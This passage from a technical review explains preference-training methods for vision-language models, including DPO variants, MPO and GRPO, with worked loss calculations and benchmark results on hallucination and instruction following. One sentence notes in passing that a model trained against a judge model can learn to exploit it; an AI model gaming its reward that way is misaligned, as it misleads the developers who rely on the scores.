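| Change multiplied by $\beta$ | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The scaled margin is $0.1 - (-0.3) = 0.4$, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.51$. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The wrong answer was about 7.4 times as likely as the right one under the reference model, and training reversed that ratio.

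The next update follows the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-0.4)\,\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y_c \mid v,x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_r \mid v,x)\big]$$

Moving against this gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$ weights the pair. It was 0.5 at the start, and would be 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

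The loss depends only on the margin. If the log-probabilities had instead fallen to −22 and −24, the margin would still be 0.4, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely than before training.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If both answers in a pair open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both sums and cancel, so the training signal begins where the answers diverge. Two answers written independently differ almost from the first word, so the signal reflects differences in style and length as well as in facts.

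### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs for VLMs mostly come from four sources. The examples in the first two rows below are made up, and the others come from published training data.

| Source | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A person corrects the model | Nobody is on the motorcycle. | The rider is a woman. |
| A stronger model ranks two answers | The man is wearing a yellow shirt. | The man is wearing a yellow shirt and a watch. |
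| CLIP ranks two captions | A man in orange shirt kicking a soccer ball. | A group of people kicking a soccer ball. |
| The model inserts an error into its own answer | A man holds a kite and is enjoying his time outdoors. | A man holds a kite, and there is a table nearby. |

RLHF-V uses human correction, which gives the most precise signal. An annotator rewrites only the false part of an answer, so training on the original and corrected versions teaches the model to replace one specific claim. Correcting an answer takes more work than choosing a preferred one.

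Having a stronger model rank the answers removes the human labour. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, describe earlier projects that used GPT-4V or GPT-4 for this, and object that access costs money, that the scores are coarse, and that the judge also hallucinates. If the judge misses the invented watch in the example above and prefers the more detailed answer, the pair trains the model to mention watches that aren't in the photograph instead of leaving them out.

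#### Ranking with CLIP

Ouali and colleagues replaced the judge with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. To test whether this could work, they first had GPT-4 introduce an error into each of 1,000 good captions in three ways, by adding an object, changing an attribute or changing a relation. In a caption about a black dog standing on grass in an orange vest, GPT-4 added a small ball, made the dog dark brown, or had the dog sitting. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the false caption a higher probability than the true one in 61, 76 and 119 cases respectively. In these cases, CLIP ranked the true caption higher 83% of the time for added objects, and at least 59% of the time for every type of error.

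To make training data, Ouali and colleagues had small VLMs caption images from the data already used for instruction tuning. They dropped captions that were long or matched the image poorly, then kept pairs of similar length whose CLIP scores differed by a clear margin, which left 700,000 caption pairs. Another 50,000 pairs were answers to questions, which a language model had written from the captions.

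After DPO on these pairs, the share of objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that were absent from the image fell from 7.8% to 3.7% on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. The descriptions covered slightly fewer of the objects present, 47.8% instead of 51.0%. Average accuracy on nine image classification datasets rose from 40.0% to 47.4%, although the encoder stayed frozen. But the GQA score fell from 62.0 to 59.3.

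CLIP can also teach a model to use specific names, as one pair from the training data shows. The chosen caption mentions an Apple computer with a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. Both seem to describe the same scene, so the pair mainly rewards naming the brand. Using specific names would help with classification, where the model has to tell breeds of dog or makes of car apart, but it wouldn't necessarily make descriptions more truthful.

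The choice of ranker also matters. MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, a small VLM, scored 81.4 on AMBER before DPO and 85.3 after training on pairs ranked by a large CLIP model. Training on pairs ranked by a smaller, original CLIP model instead lowered the score to 79.8. A SigLIP ranker of similar size gave 85.0, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. Even the large CLIP model's rankings improved this model only on the yes-or-no half of the benchmark, and invented objects in its descriptions rose from 3.8% to 4.2%.

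#### Errors inserted on purpose

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, needed no judge. Their method, APASI, treats the model's own description as the chosen answer and adds hallucinations to a copy of it to make the rejected one. These hallucinations imitate the errors VLMs usually make. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B invented, 98% were ones that often appear in its descriptions alongside objects that really were in the image. Its errors also tended to come late in a description.

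APASI therefore counts which objects the model often mentions together. It picks about a fifth of the sentences in a description, favouring later ones, and replaces each with a sentence about a likely but absent object. The model writes the new sentence without seeing the image, from an opening such as "There is a table". For the man with the kite, the model added that the table was possibly for holding the kite. Training on the pair teaches the model not to add furniture just because it would fit the scene.

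Lu and colleagues made about 23,000 such pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and varied how they inserted the errors. The figures are the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image.

| Replacement in the rejected answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0% |
| Sentence about a likely absent object | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% |
| Single object word swapped for another | 49.6% |
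| Sentence written without the image, with no object imposed | 66.7% |

A rejected answer has to be both false and something the model is likely to write. The word swaps barely helped, probably because they produced absurdities, such as a man holding a car with long streamers, that the model was unlikely to write anyway. The method in the last row did worse than no training. When the model wrote the rejected answers without guidance, they were often true, such as that the kite was flying high, and DPO then trained it to avoid true statements.

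Increasing the data to 130,000 pairs reduced the share considerably, to 23.2%. The score on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell from 85.9 to 85.0. The chosen answers are the model's own descriptions, including any errors they already contain, so APASI can teach the model to avoid likely additions but can't supply facts it missed.

### Adding imitation back in

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, wanted to use preference pairs for reasoning, not only for hallucination. When they trained on a large set with DPO alone, models sometimes repeated themselves or gave incoherent explanations. Their remedy, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), is a weighted sum of three losses:

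$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q \mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}$$

The quality loss is computed for each answer separately. It pushes the scaled change in the chosen answer's log-probability above a running average $\delta$, and the rejected answer's below it. The generation loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by the answer's length.

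In the numerical example, with $\delta$ at zero, the quality loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.1) - \ln\sigma(0.3) \approx 1.20$. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens, its generation loss is $19/20 = 0.95$. If both answers had become less likely, with log-probabilities of −22 and −24, the DPO loss would be unchanged, but the generation loss would rise to 1.10, penalising the drop in the chosen answer's probability.

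Wang and colleagues built about three million preference pairs from the answers of InternVL2, an open family of VLMs. For questions with a known answer, they marked solutions that reached it as chosen and the others as rejected. For open questions, they cut the model's answer in half and had the model write a new ending without the image. They marked the original answer as chosen and the version with the new ending as rejected, so that training would favour reasons that come from the picture. One question asked where a woman in a picture was. With the image, the model supported "a public park" by describing the bench's decorative back. Without the image, it gave the general reason that a private garden would have fewer communal spaces.

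This method worked, although it resembles the variant that failed for Lu and colleagues. On a hallucination test, the share of InternVL2-8B's responses with invented objects fell from 18.4% to 7.6%. In that experiment, the chosen answers came from another project, RLAIF-V, and the model rewrote half of each answer instead of a sentence or so. Either difference would make the rejected answer more likely to be the worse one.

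Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned InternVL2-8B on only the chosen answers, to check whether the rejected answers mattered. The scores are for step-by-step answers.

| Training | M3CoT, science reasoning | MathVista, mathematics with images | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| Chosen answers only | 67.8 | 64.2 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 88.1 |

On MathVista, imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The gap between imitation and MPO is largest on M3CoT, but the training data drew partly on M3CoT questions, so that result is weaker evidence about reasoning in general. In a separate comparison of losses, DPO alone did little to make step-by-step answers better than direct ones, but DPO with the imitation loss did make them better.

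### Learning from fresh answers

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. As the model changes, those answers become less like what it would write. One remedy is to make new pairs with the latest model and train again. Three rounds of APASI, with fewer inserted errors each time, lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object to 31.7%, compared with 38.1% after one round.

Online reinforcement learning goes further and has the model write new answers throughout training. The older algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an extra network to estimate how well an answer is likely to do, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point to its cost in computation and memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes that network by comparing answers with each other. As *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning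 and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) sets it out for image inputs, the model writes $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Suppose the model answers the question about the shirt four times, and only one answer is right. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them.

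DPO requires only a judgement of which of two answers is better, while GRPO requires a score for every answer the model might produce. Answers to a sum or a multiple-choice question are easy to score. For a description of a street scene, the developer has to rely on another model as judge, which the VLM can learn to exploit, as in RLHF. *WMVLM* (2026) describes a trade-off between memory and exploration, in which DPO uses less memory but the model can't try out answers beyond those in the data.

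### DPO in current training recipes

Qwen2.5-VL, a leading open model in early 2025, still ended its training with DPO. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by one pass of DPO over preference data with images and text, with the encoder frozen in both stages. *Flash-VL 2B* (2025), which describes a small model built for speed, reports a final DPO stage on 87,000 examples. This stage trained only 10.7 million weights, in the language model and connector.

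By August 2025, DPO was becoming a way to prepare models for online training. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a DPO stage that adds an imitation loss and updates the whole model, including the vision modules. A GRPO stage then updates only the language model. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, used MPO and then GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. They argue that the stages complement each other. The offline stage saves computation because several models can share the same stored answers, and a model that starts the online stage stronger trains more stably and needs fewer steps.

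Qwen dropped DPO for its next generation of models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the final training stage uses an online method called SAPO. For the reasoning part, the developers sampled 16 answers to each question and removed questions that the model never got right or got right more than 90% of the time, because it could learn little from them. Fixed rules scored answers that a program could check, and other Qwen models judged open-ended answers against a reference answer. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a sister model that also handles audio, likewise describes fine-tuning, then distillation, then training with rewards.

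The 2026 recipes mostly continue in this direction. *Youtu-VL* (2026) reports several stages of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *LoopVL* used only 6 million tokens for this reinforcement learning, less than a thousandth of the number used for supervised fine-tuning.

DPO is still common in research, where its low compute requirements and fixed data make experiments easier to compare. *Learning What Matters* (2026), for example, trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO for three passes on eight GPUs, with $\beta = 0.1$. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the same as in CLIP-DPO and one-fortieth of the peak rate Youtu-VL's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. Much of the evidence on how preference training affects VLMs therefore comes from DPO on models of about 7 billion parameters, while the largest open models increasingly learn from online rewards.

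## How does preference training on images go wrong, and what repairs it?

A model can lower the DPO loss without getting better at describing images. It may ignore the image, make both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, learn little from answers it would never write, or train mostly on easy pairs.

### Learning the preference from text alone

A model can sort some preference pairs without using the image. If the rejected answer describes a man in an ordinary street as wearing a crown, the model can recognise it as the worse answer because crowns are rare. Training then makes the model less likely to mention a crown when describing any photograph, including one of a man wearing a crown.

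In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much the images contribute to DPO. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, which scores answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so it could have been too small to detect a slight benefit from the images. But ordinary DPO had only raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28, and that gain evidently didn't depend on the images. Adding more preference pairs didn't improve DPO's results.

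Their repair, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. If $v$ is the original image and $v'$ a damaged version, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid v,x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid v',x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid v',x)}\right)$$

If training makes the chosen answer more likely by the same factor on both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls only if the answer becomes more likely by a larger factor on the original image than on the damaged one, $v'$. Wang and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20% of the original as $v'$.

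The table compares mDPO with ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs. Object HalBench counts replies that mention at least one object that is not in the image. Coverage, measured on AMBER, is the share of objects in the image that the model mentions.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Replies with an invented object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
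| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, so it invented fewer objects partly by mentioning fewer. About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the eight question types, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes such as colour, Bunny scored 3.92 before preference training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. The image term seems to have taught the model to check whether something is there more than to describe it accurately.

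The choice of damaged image greatly affects the result. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a crop, 40.7% of Bunny's replies still contained an invented object. They suggest that an unrelated image is too easy to tell from the right one. But a model can also take a shortcut with crops, by learning to recognise cropping instead of comparing what the images show.

#### A second real image

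*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses real images instead of damaged ones. It studies pathology VLMs, which answer questions about scanned tissue slides that may hold billions of pixels. Editing such a slide convincingly is impractical, but pathology reports record the same findings for many patients. The paper's method, Pair-DPO, takes one question, such as whether a breast tumour contains necrosis (dead tissue), and two slides whose reports give opposite answers.

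Let $r(v,y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. If $y_A$ is true of slide $v_A$ and $y_B$ is true of slide $v_B$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(v_A,y_A) - r(v_B,y_A)]\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(v_B,y_B) - r(v_A,y_B)]\big)$$

Each bracket holds the answer fixed and changes the slide. The two slides share the question, the type of cancer and the hospital or other site that supplied the tissue. If $c$ is this shared context, we can write the reward as $r(v,y) = \bar{r}(y,c) + \delta(y,v,c)$. The first term includes everything the model could guess from the context, such as how common necrosis is in that cancer. It is the same for both slides, so it cancels and leaves only $\delta$, the part that depends on the tissue. In ordinary DPO the two answers differ, so $\bar{r}(y_c,c) - \bar{r}(y_r,c)$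 remains, and the model can lower the loss by learning which answer is more common.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by training the same starting model for 2,000 steps with each. Sensitivity, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the model's probabilities for the answer options change between paired slides. Direction is the share of relevant answer changes that go the right way, where chance is 50%.

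| Further training | Sensitivity | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning and mDPO | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuning and Pair-DPO | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| mDPO pairs only | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Pair-DPO pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8% |

For mDPO, the damaged slide lacks the tiles that show the relevant tissue. Training on these pairs alone lowered sensitivity slightly, which fits the suspicion that the model learned to spot missing tiles. Pair-DPO is clearly better on sensitivity, but the confidence intervals for direction overlap. Even its best sensitivity, 0.190, is low, so the answers still depend only weakly on the slide. This may be partly because a report describes the whole specimen, while each slide shows one section.

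Pair-DPO also works on ordinary photographs, but most of the gain in accuracy there comes from the paired examples rather than the loss. Zhang and colleagues used NaturalBench, which asks the same question about two images for which the correct answers differ, and counted a group of four answers as correct only if all four were right. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 8.4% of groups right before training, 18.4% after fine-tuning on the pairs and 21.0% after Pair-DPO. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 30.3%, 38.9% and 39.8%. Fine-tuning probably does well here because a model that ignores the image can't predict both answers to the same question. Across eight models, Pair-DPO still raised sensitivity by 6% to 25% over fine-tuning.

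### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen answer loses probability. In the earlier example of the shirt, the reference log-probabilities were −20 for the chosen answer and −18 for the rejected one. If training moves them to −22 and −26, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times (-8)\big) = -\ln\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.44$$

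This loss is well below its starting value of 0.69, but the chosen answer is now about 14% as likely as before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be worse than either answer in it.

Wang and colleagues often saw this decline when they trained VLMs with DPO, and mDPO counters it with an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid v,x)} - \delta\right)$$

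Here $\delta$ is a target for the chosen answer's reward, which they set to zero. In the example, the anchor loss is 0.80. It would be 0.69 if the chosen answer had kept its original probability and 0.60 if its log-probability had risen to −18. The anchor therefore penalises a drop in the chosen answer's probability but doesn't rule it out.

The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image term and the anchor. Adding the anchor alone raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding the image term alone raised it to 2.50. Adding both raised it to 2.96, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

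Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, included both terms in a method called OPA-DPO and removed them one at a time. With both, LLaVA-1.5-7B got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in 0.6% of its AMBER descriptions. The share was 6.7% without the anchor and 15.7% without the image term, so both terms help prevent this repetition. The image term may help because it also raises the probability of good answers on the intact image.

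#### What happens over longer training

In *SynPO*, Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tracked rewards during DPO training on video captions. The rewards of the chosen and rejected captions fell together, especially at higher learning rates. The rejected captions consistently produced larger gradients than the chosen ones, so training mostly made the rejected captions less likely. In general language ability, the DPO model at first overtook one trained by supervised fine-tuning, then dropped below it as training went on.

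They trace the imbalance to the logarithm in the loss. Lowering a probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it by only 0.41, so it's easier to widen the margin by lowering probabilities. They also call DPO's derivation unsound, because RLHF holds the reward fixed while it trains the model and DPO does not. This argument is less convincing than their measurements, since the derivation concerns only the best possible solution, not how training reaches it.

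Their replacement loss, SynPO, compares average token probabilities and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SynPO}} = -\big[\sigma\big(\alpha G(y_c) - \alpha G(y_r)\big) + \lambda A(y_c)\big]$$

$G$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, $A$ is their ordinary mean, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each part. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $G$ is 0.3 and $A$ is 0.5. $G$ therefore responds strongly to unlikely tokens, which tend to carry more of the meaning, while $A$ gives more weight to the common words that keep a sentence grammatical.

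AuroraCap, a video captioning model, scored 2.18 on a detailed captioning benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, 2.23 after DPO and 2.43 after SynPO. Without the $\lambda A$ term, SynPO scored 2.35, so more than half of its advantage over DPO came from the new comparison. SynPO also took about 20% less time to train. DPO still slightly beat fine-tuning here, which suggests that stopping early can avoid much of the damage. Dang and colleagues add that most DPO experiments use very low learning rates, which keep the model close to its starting point and hide the problem.

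### Answers the model would hardly ever write

Many preference pairs contain a correction from a person or a stronger model. The correction may be accurate but phrased in a way the model being trained would almost never produce. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, and off-policy otherwise. They argue that DPO can hardly learn from off-policy answers.

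Their argument starts from the KL penalty for drifting away from the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, a trained model that gives it a noticeable probability incurs an enormous penalty. In DPO, the weight on each pair creates the same obstacle. Suppose a corrected answer has a reference log-probability of −200, early updates raise it to −160, and the rejected answer's log-probability doesn't change. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is already 4, so the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02. The pair now has little effect on training, even though the model still has practically no chance of writing the corrected answer.

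Off-policy answers are better seen as inefficient training data than as useless. In CLIP-DPO, for instance, Ouali and colleagues trained LLaVA on captions from other small VLMs and still roughly halved its object hallucinations. Yang and colleagues claim that a model can never learn a strictly off-policy answer, but this holds only for answers to which the reference model assigns zero probability, and language models give every sequence of tokens some probability.

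The remedy is to make the corrections likely before DPO begins:

1. The model answers a set of prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V marks the false sentences in each answer and corrects them with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answers and on good reference answers.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model.

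Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples. The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Fine-tuning and DPO each helped, and combining them worked far better than either alone. But the combination made the 7B model more cautious. Its coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest version of POPE fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered yes less often.

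On 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, DPO alone left the probability of the revisions almost unchanged, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised it. This matches the theory, but fine-tuning used a learning rate twenty times that of DPO, which would also make it move the model further. The main comparison doesn't show that being on-policy is what matters either, because the extra fine-tuning stage also gives the model two more passes over good answers. A fairer control would add the same amount of fine-tuning on good answers to other prompts, then run DPO on the original pairs.

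### Too much practice on easy pairs

DPO reduces hallucination but often weakens general ability. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) attribute this loss to pairs in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. DPO already gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but the weight shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.6 lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.35.

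In one study, researchers held out a tenth of a set of 180,000 preference pairs and sorted it by difficulty. Throughout training, the rewards for easy pairs stayed above those for hard pairs. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because any learner would do better on easier cases. The researchers ran a more direct test by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on one quarter of the data at a time. When they used CLIP to rank difficulty, 41.3% of Object HalBench replies contained an invented object after training on the hardest quarter, against 52.7% after training on the easiest. When they used a VLM to rank difficulty, the two figures were nearly equal, at 46.7% and 46.3%. The hardest pairs also include mistakes, such as rejected answers that are true.

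DA-DPO uses CLIP and LLaVA to score the difficulty of each preference pair. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA computes how likely each answer is. A large gap in favour of the chosen answer marks an easy pair. DA-DPO converts each model's gap to a number between 0 and 1, averages the two with more weight on the model that ranks more pairs correctly, and adds 1. It then multiplies the usual $\beta$ by the result, $\hat\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the effective $\beta$ is about 0.2 for the hardest pairs and about 0.4 for the easiest.

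Because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, doubling it for the easiest pairs initially gives them twice the influence of the hardest ones. Their influence becomes smaller only once the chosen answer's log-probability has gained about 4.4 on the rejected answer's. DA-DPO therefore still trains on easy pairs at first, but stops sooner.

In their main comparison, Qiu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.2$ for DA-DPO and $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. They also report results for other values of $\beta$, which make DA-DPO's advantage look smaller. SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test of general image understanding.

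| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER hallucination rate | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.4% | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7% | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 30.0% | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4% | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 28.0% | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 25.8% | 56.4 | 58.4 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 gives plain DPO most of the improvement on AMBER and GQA. The other method's advantage on SEED-Bench remains, though scores there vary erratically with $\beta$ for both methods. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs gave 56.3 on GQA and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. If easy pairs were the main cause of the lost ability, deleting them should have raised both scores.

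### Several repairs at once

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, combine several of these ideas. The model writes both answers in every pair, so the data stay close to what it would normally say, and the difference between the answers comes from a change to the image. P²-DPO makes two kinds of pair:

- For detail, it uses the model's attention to find the relevant region. The chosen answer comes from the image plus an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer from an image with the region partly erased.
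- For robustness, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image. The chosen answer comes from the clean image, with a decoding method that favours words the clean image makes more likely than the noisy one does.

A filter keeps only fluent pairs in which the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities falls within a set range, so it excludes pairs that are extremely easy or extremely hard for the model. A further loss resembles mDPO's image term. If $v^+$ is the image with the enlarged region and $v^-$ the image with the region erased, it is

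$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid v^+,x)}{p_\theta(y_c \mid v^-,x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid v^+,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid v^-,x)}\right)$$

The second term comes from the frozen reference model, so training can lower this loss only by making the chosen answer depend more on the region. P²-DPO has no anchor to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely on the original image.

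The method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7% and raised its average POPE score from 85.1 to 87.4. After DPO on human corrections of answers to the same prompts, the hallucination rate was 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | AMBER hallucination rate | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.3% | 87.4 |
| Without the detail pairs | 34.7% | 85.8 |
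| Without the robustness pairs | 33.6% | 85.3 |
| Without the calibration loss | 33.1% | 86.2 |
| Without per-example weighting of the two kinds of pair | 31.2% | 86.7 |

The full method's AMBER rate is 29.3% in this table but 26.7% in the main comparison, with no explanation. That gap is larger than the apparent effect of the weighting, so only the larger differences in the table are meaningful.

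These ablations show that the parts work better together, but they don't separate the causes, because every version trains on the model's own answers and uses at least one kind of pair built from altered images. The comparison with human corrections changes who wrote the answers, how the answers differ and the loss all at once. Separating the benefit of on-policy answers from that of image-based contrasts would require two more versions. One would use pairs of the model's own answers to the unaltered image, ranked by a judge, and the other would use answers that a different model wrote from the altered images.

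## How much do the two methods improve adherence to instructions?

The preference pairs in the previous section mostly target invented content and give little direct training in following instructions. To improve adherence, researchers build examples and pairs around explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a fixed opening phrase.

The experiments start from models that have already had visual instruction tuning, so they measure what a further round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO adds. On MM-IFEval, a widely used test, both methods added about 10 points to models from 2024. The same training data added less than one point to a model from 2026.

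### How the tests score an answer

For *MIA-Bench*, Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 prompts by hand, each for a particular image, and split every prompt into its requirements. GPT-4o scores a model's response on each requirement, for a total of up to 10 points. Describing the image is usually worth the most, at 4 points when a prompt has three or more requirements and 6 when it has two.

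One prompt includes a photograph of a dog and a man playing a guitar. The model must imagine being the dog and list two objects it can see without moving its head, using bullet points and no more than 20 words. Four models received these marks.

| Answer | Dog's view (4) | Two objects (2) | Bullets (2) | Length (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: a guitar and a car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
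| InternVL-Chat-V1.5: a person, a guitar and a case | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| XComposer2: the guitar and its player, in one line | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B: a microphone stand and a guitar | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

GPT-4o lost two points because the car is behind the man, where the dog couldn't see it without turning. InternVL listed too many objects and XComposer2 ignored the format, yet all three models have the same total. Each would score 75% on a test that counted the share of requirements fully met, but zero on one that counted only fully correct answers.

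*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-IFEval, which has 400 questions. Of these, 300 are "compose-level" questions, which are open-ended requests with constraints on the answer. The other 100 are "perception-level" questions, which have a known answer that takes careful looking to find, such as which letters remain when the right half of a poster is covered. The overall score is the average over all 400 questions, so compose-level questions make up three-quarters of it.

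One compose-level question asks what might explain a dog's behaviour in a photograph and adds eight constraints. MM-IFEval checks them in three ways:

- A program counts the paragraphs, which must number exactly three. A language model first reads the constraint and passes the number to the program.
- A judge model reads the answer and decides whether it addresses the reader as "you".
- For the reassuring tone, the model under test writes a second answer without that constraint, and the judge decides whether the original answer fits the requested tone better.

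Programs can check 10 of the 32 types of constraint, some with help from the judge. The judge alone assesses the other 22.

He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, introduced VC-IFEval, whose 300 questions have constraints that depend on the image. A constraint of this kind might limit the description of a busy street to what the pedestrians are doing. The score is the mean of two quantities, each averaged over all the questions:

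$$S = \frac{\overline{\text{CFA}} + \overline{\text{IIS}}}{2}$$

For constraint-following accuracy (CFA), GPT-4o judges whether the answer satisfies the constraints. For the image influence score (IIS), it judges whether the answer is better than one the same model wrote without the image. An answer that satisfies every constraint scores 1 if GPT-4o prefers it to the one written without the image, and 0.5 if not.

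The dog prompt shows why the comparison is useful. Without the photograph, a model could still list grass and a lead in two short bullets, which would earn six of MIA-Bench's ten points. Comparing that answer with one that mentions the guitar should show that the model was guessing. However, IIS also rises if training makes the model's answers without the image worse, for example by teaching it to reply that it can't see a picture, and the combined score doesn't show whether this has happened.

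### Training on constraints

Ding and colleagues made their training data with the pipeline that also produced MM-IFEval:

1. They drop images with low resolution or little content.
2. GPT-4o chooses or writes a task that suits the image. Where an image already has a suitable question, they reuse it.
3. A language model adds constraints, and a further check removes any that conflict with the task.
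4. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, a much larger VLM than the ones they train, writes the answer. A filter keeps answers that satisfy at least 80% of the constraints.

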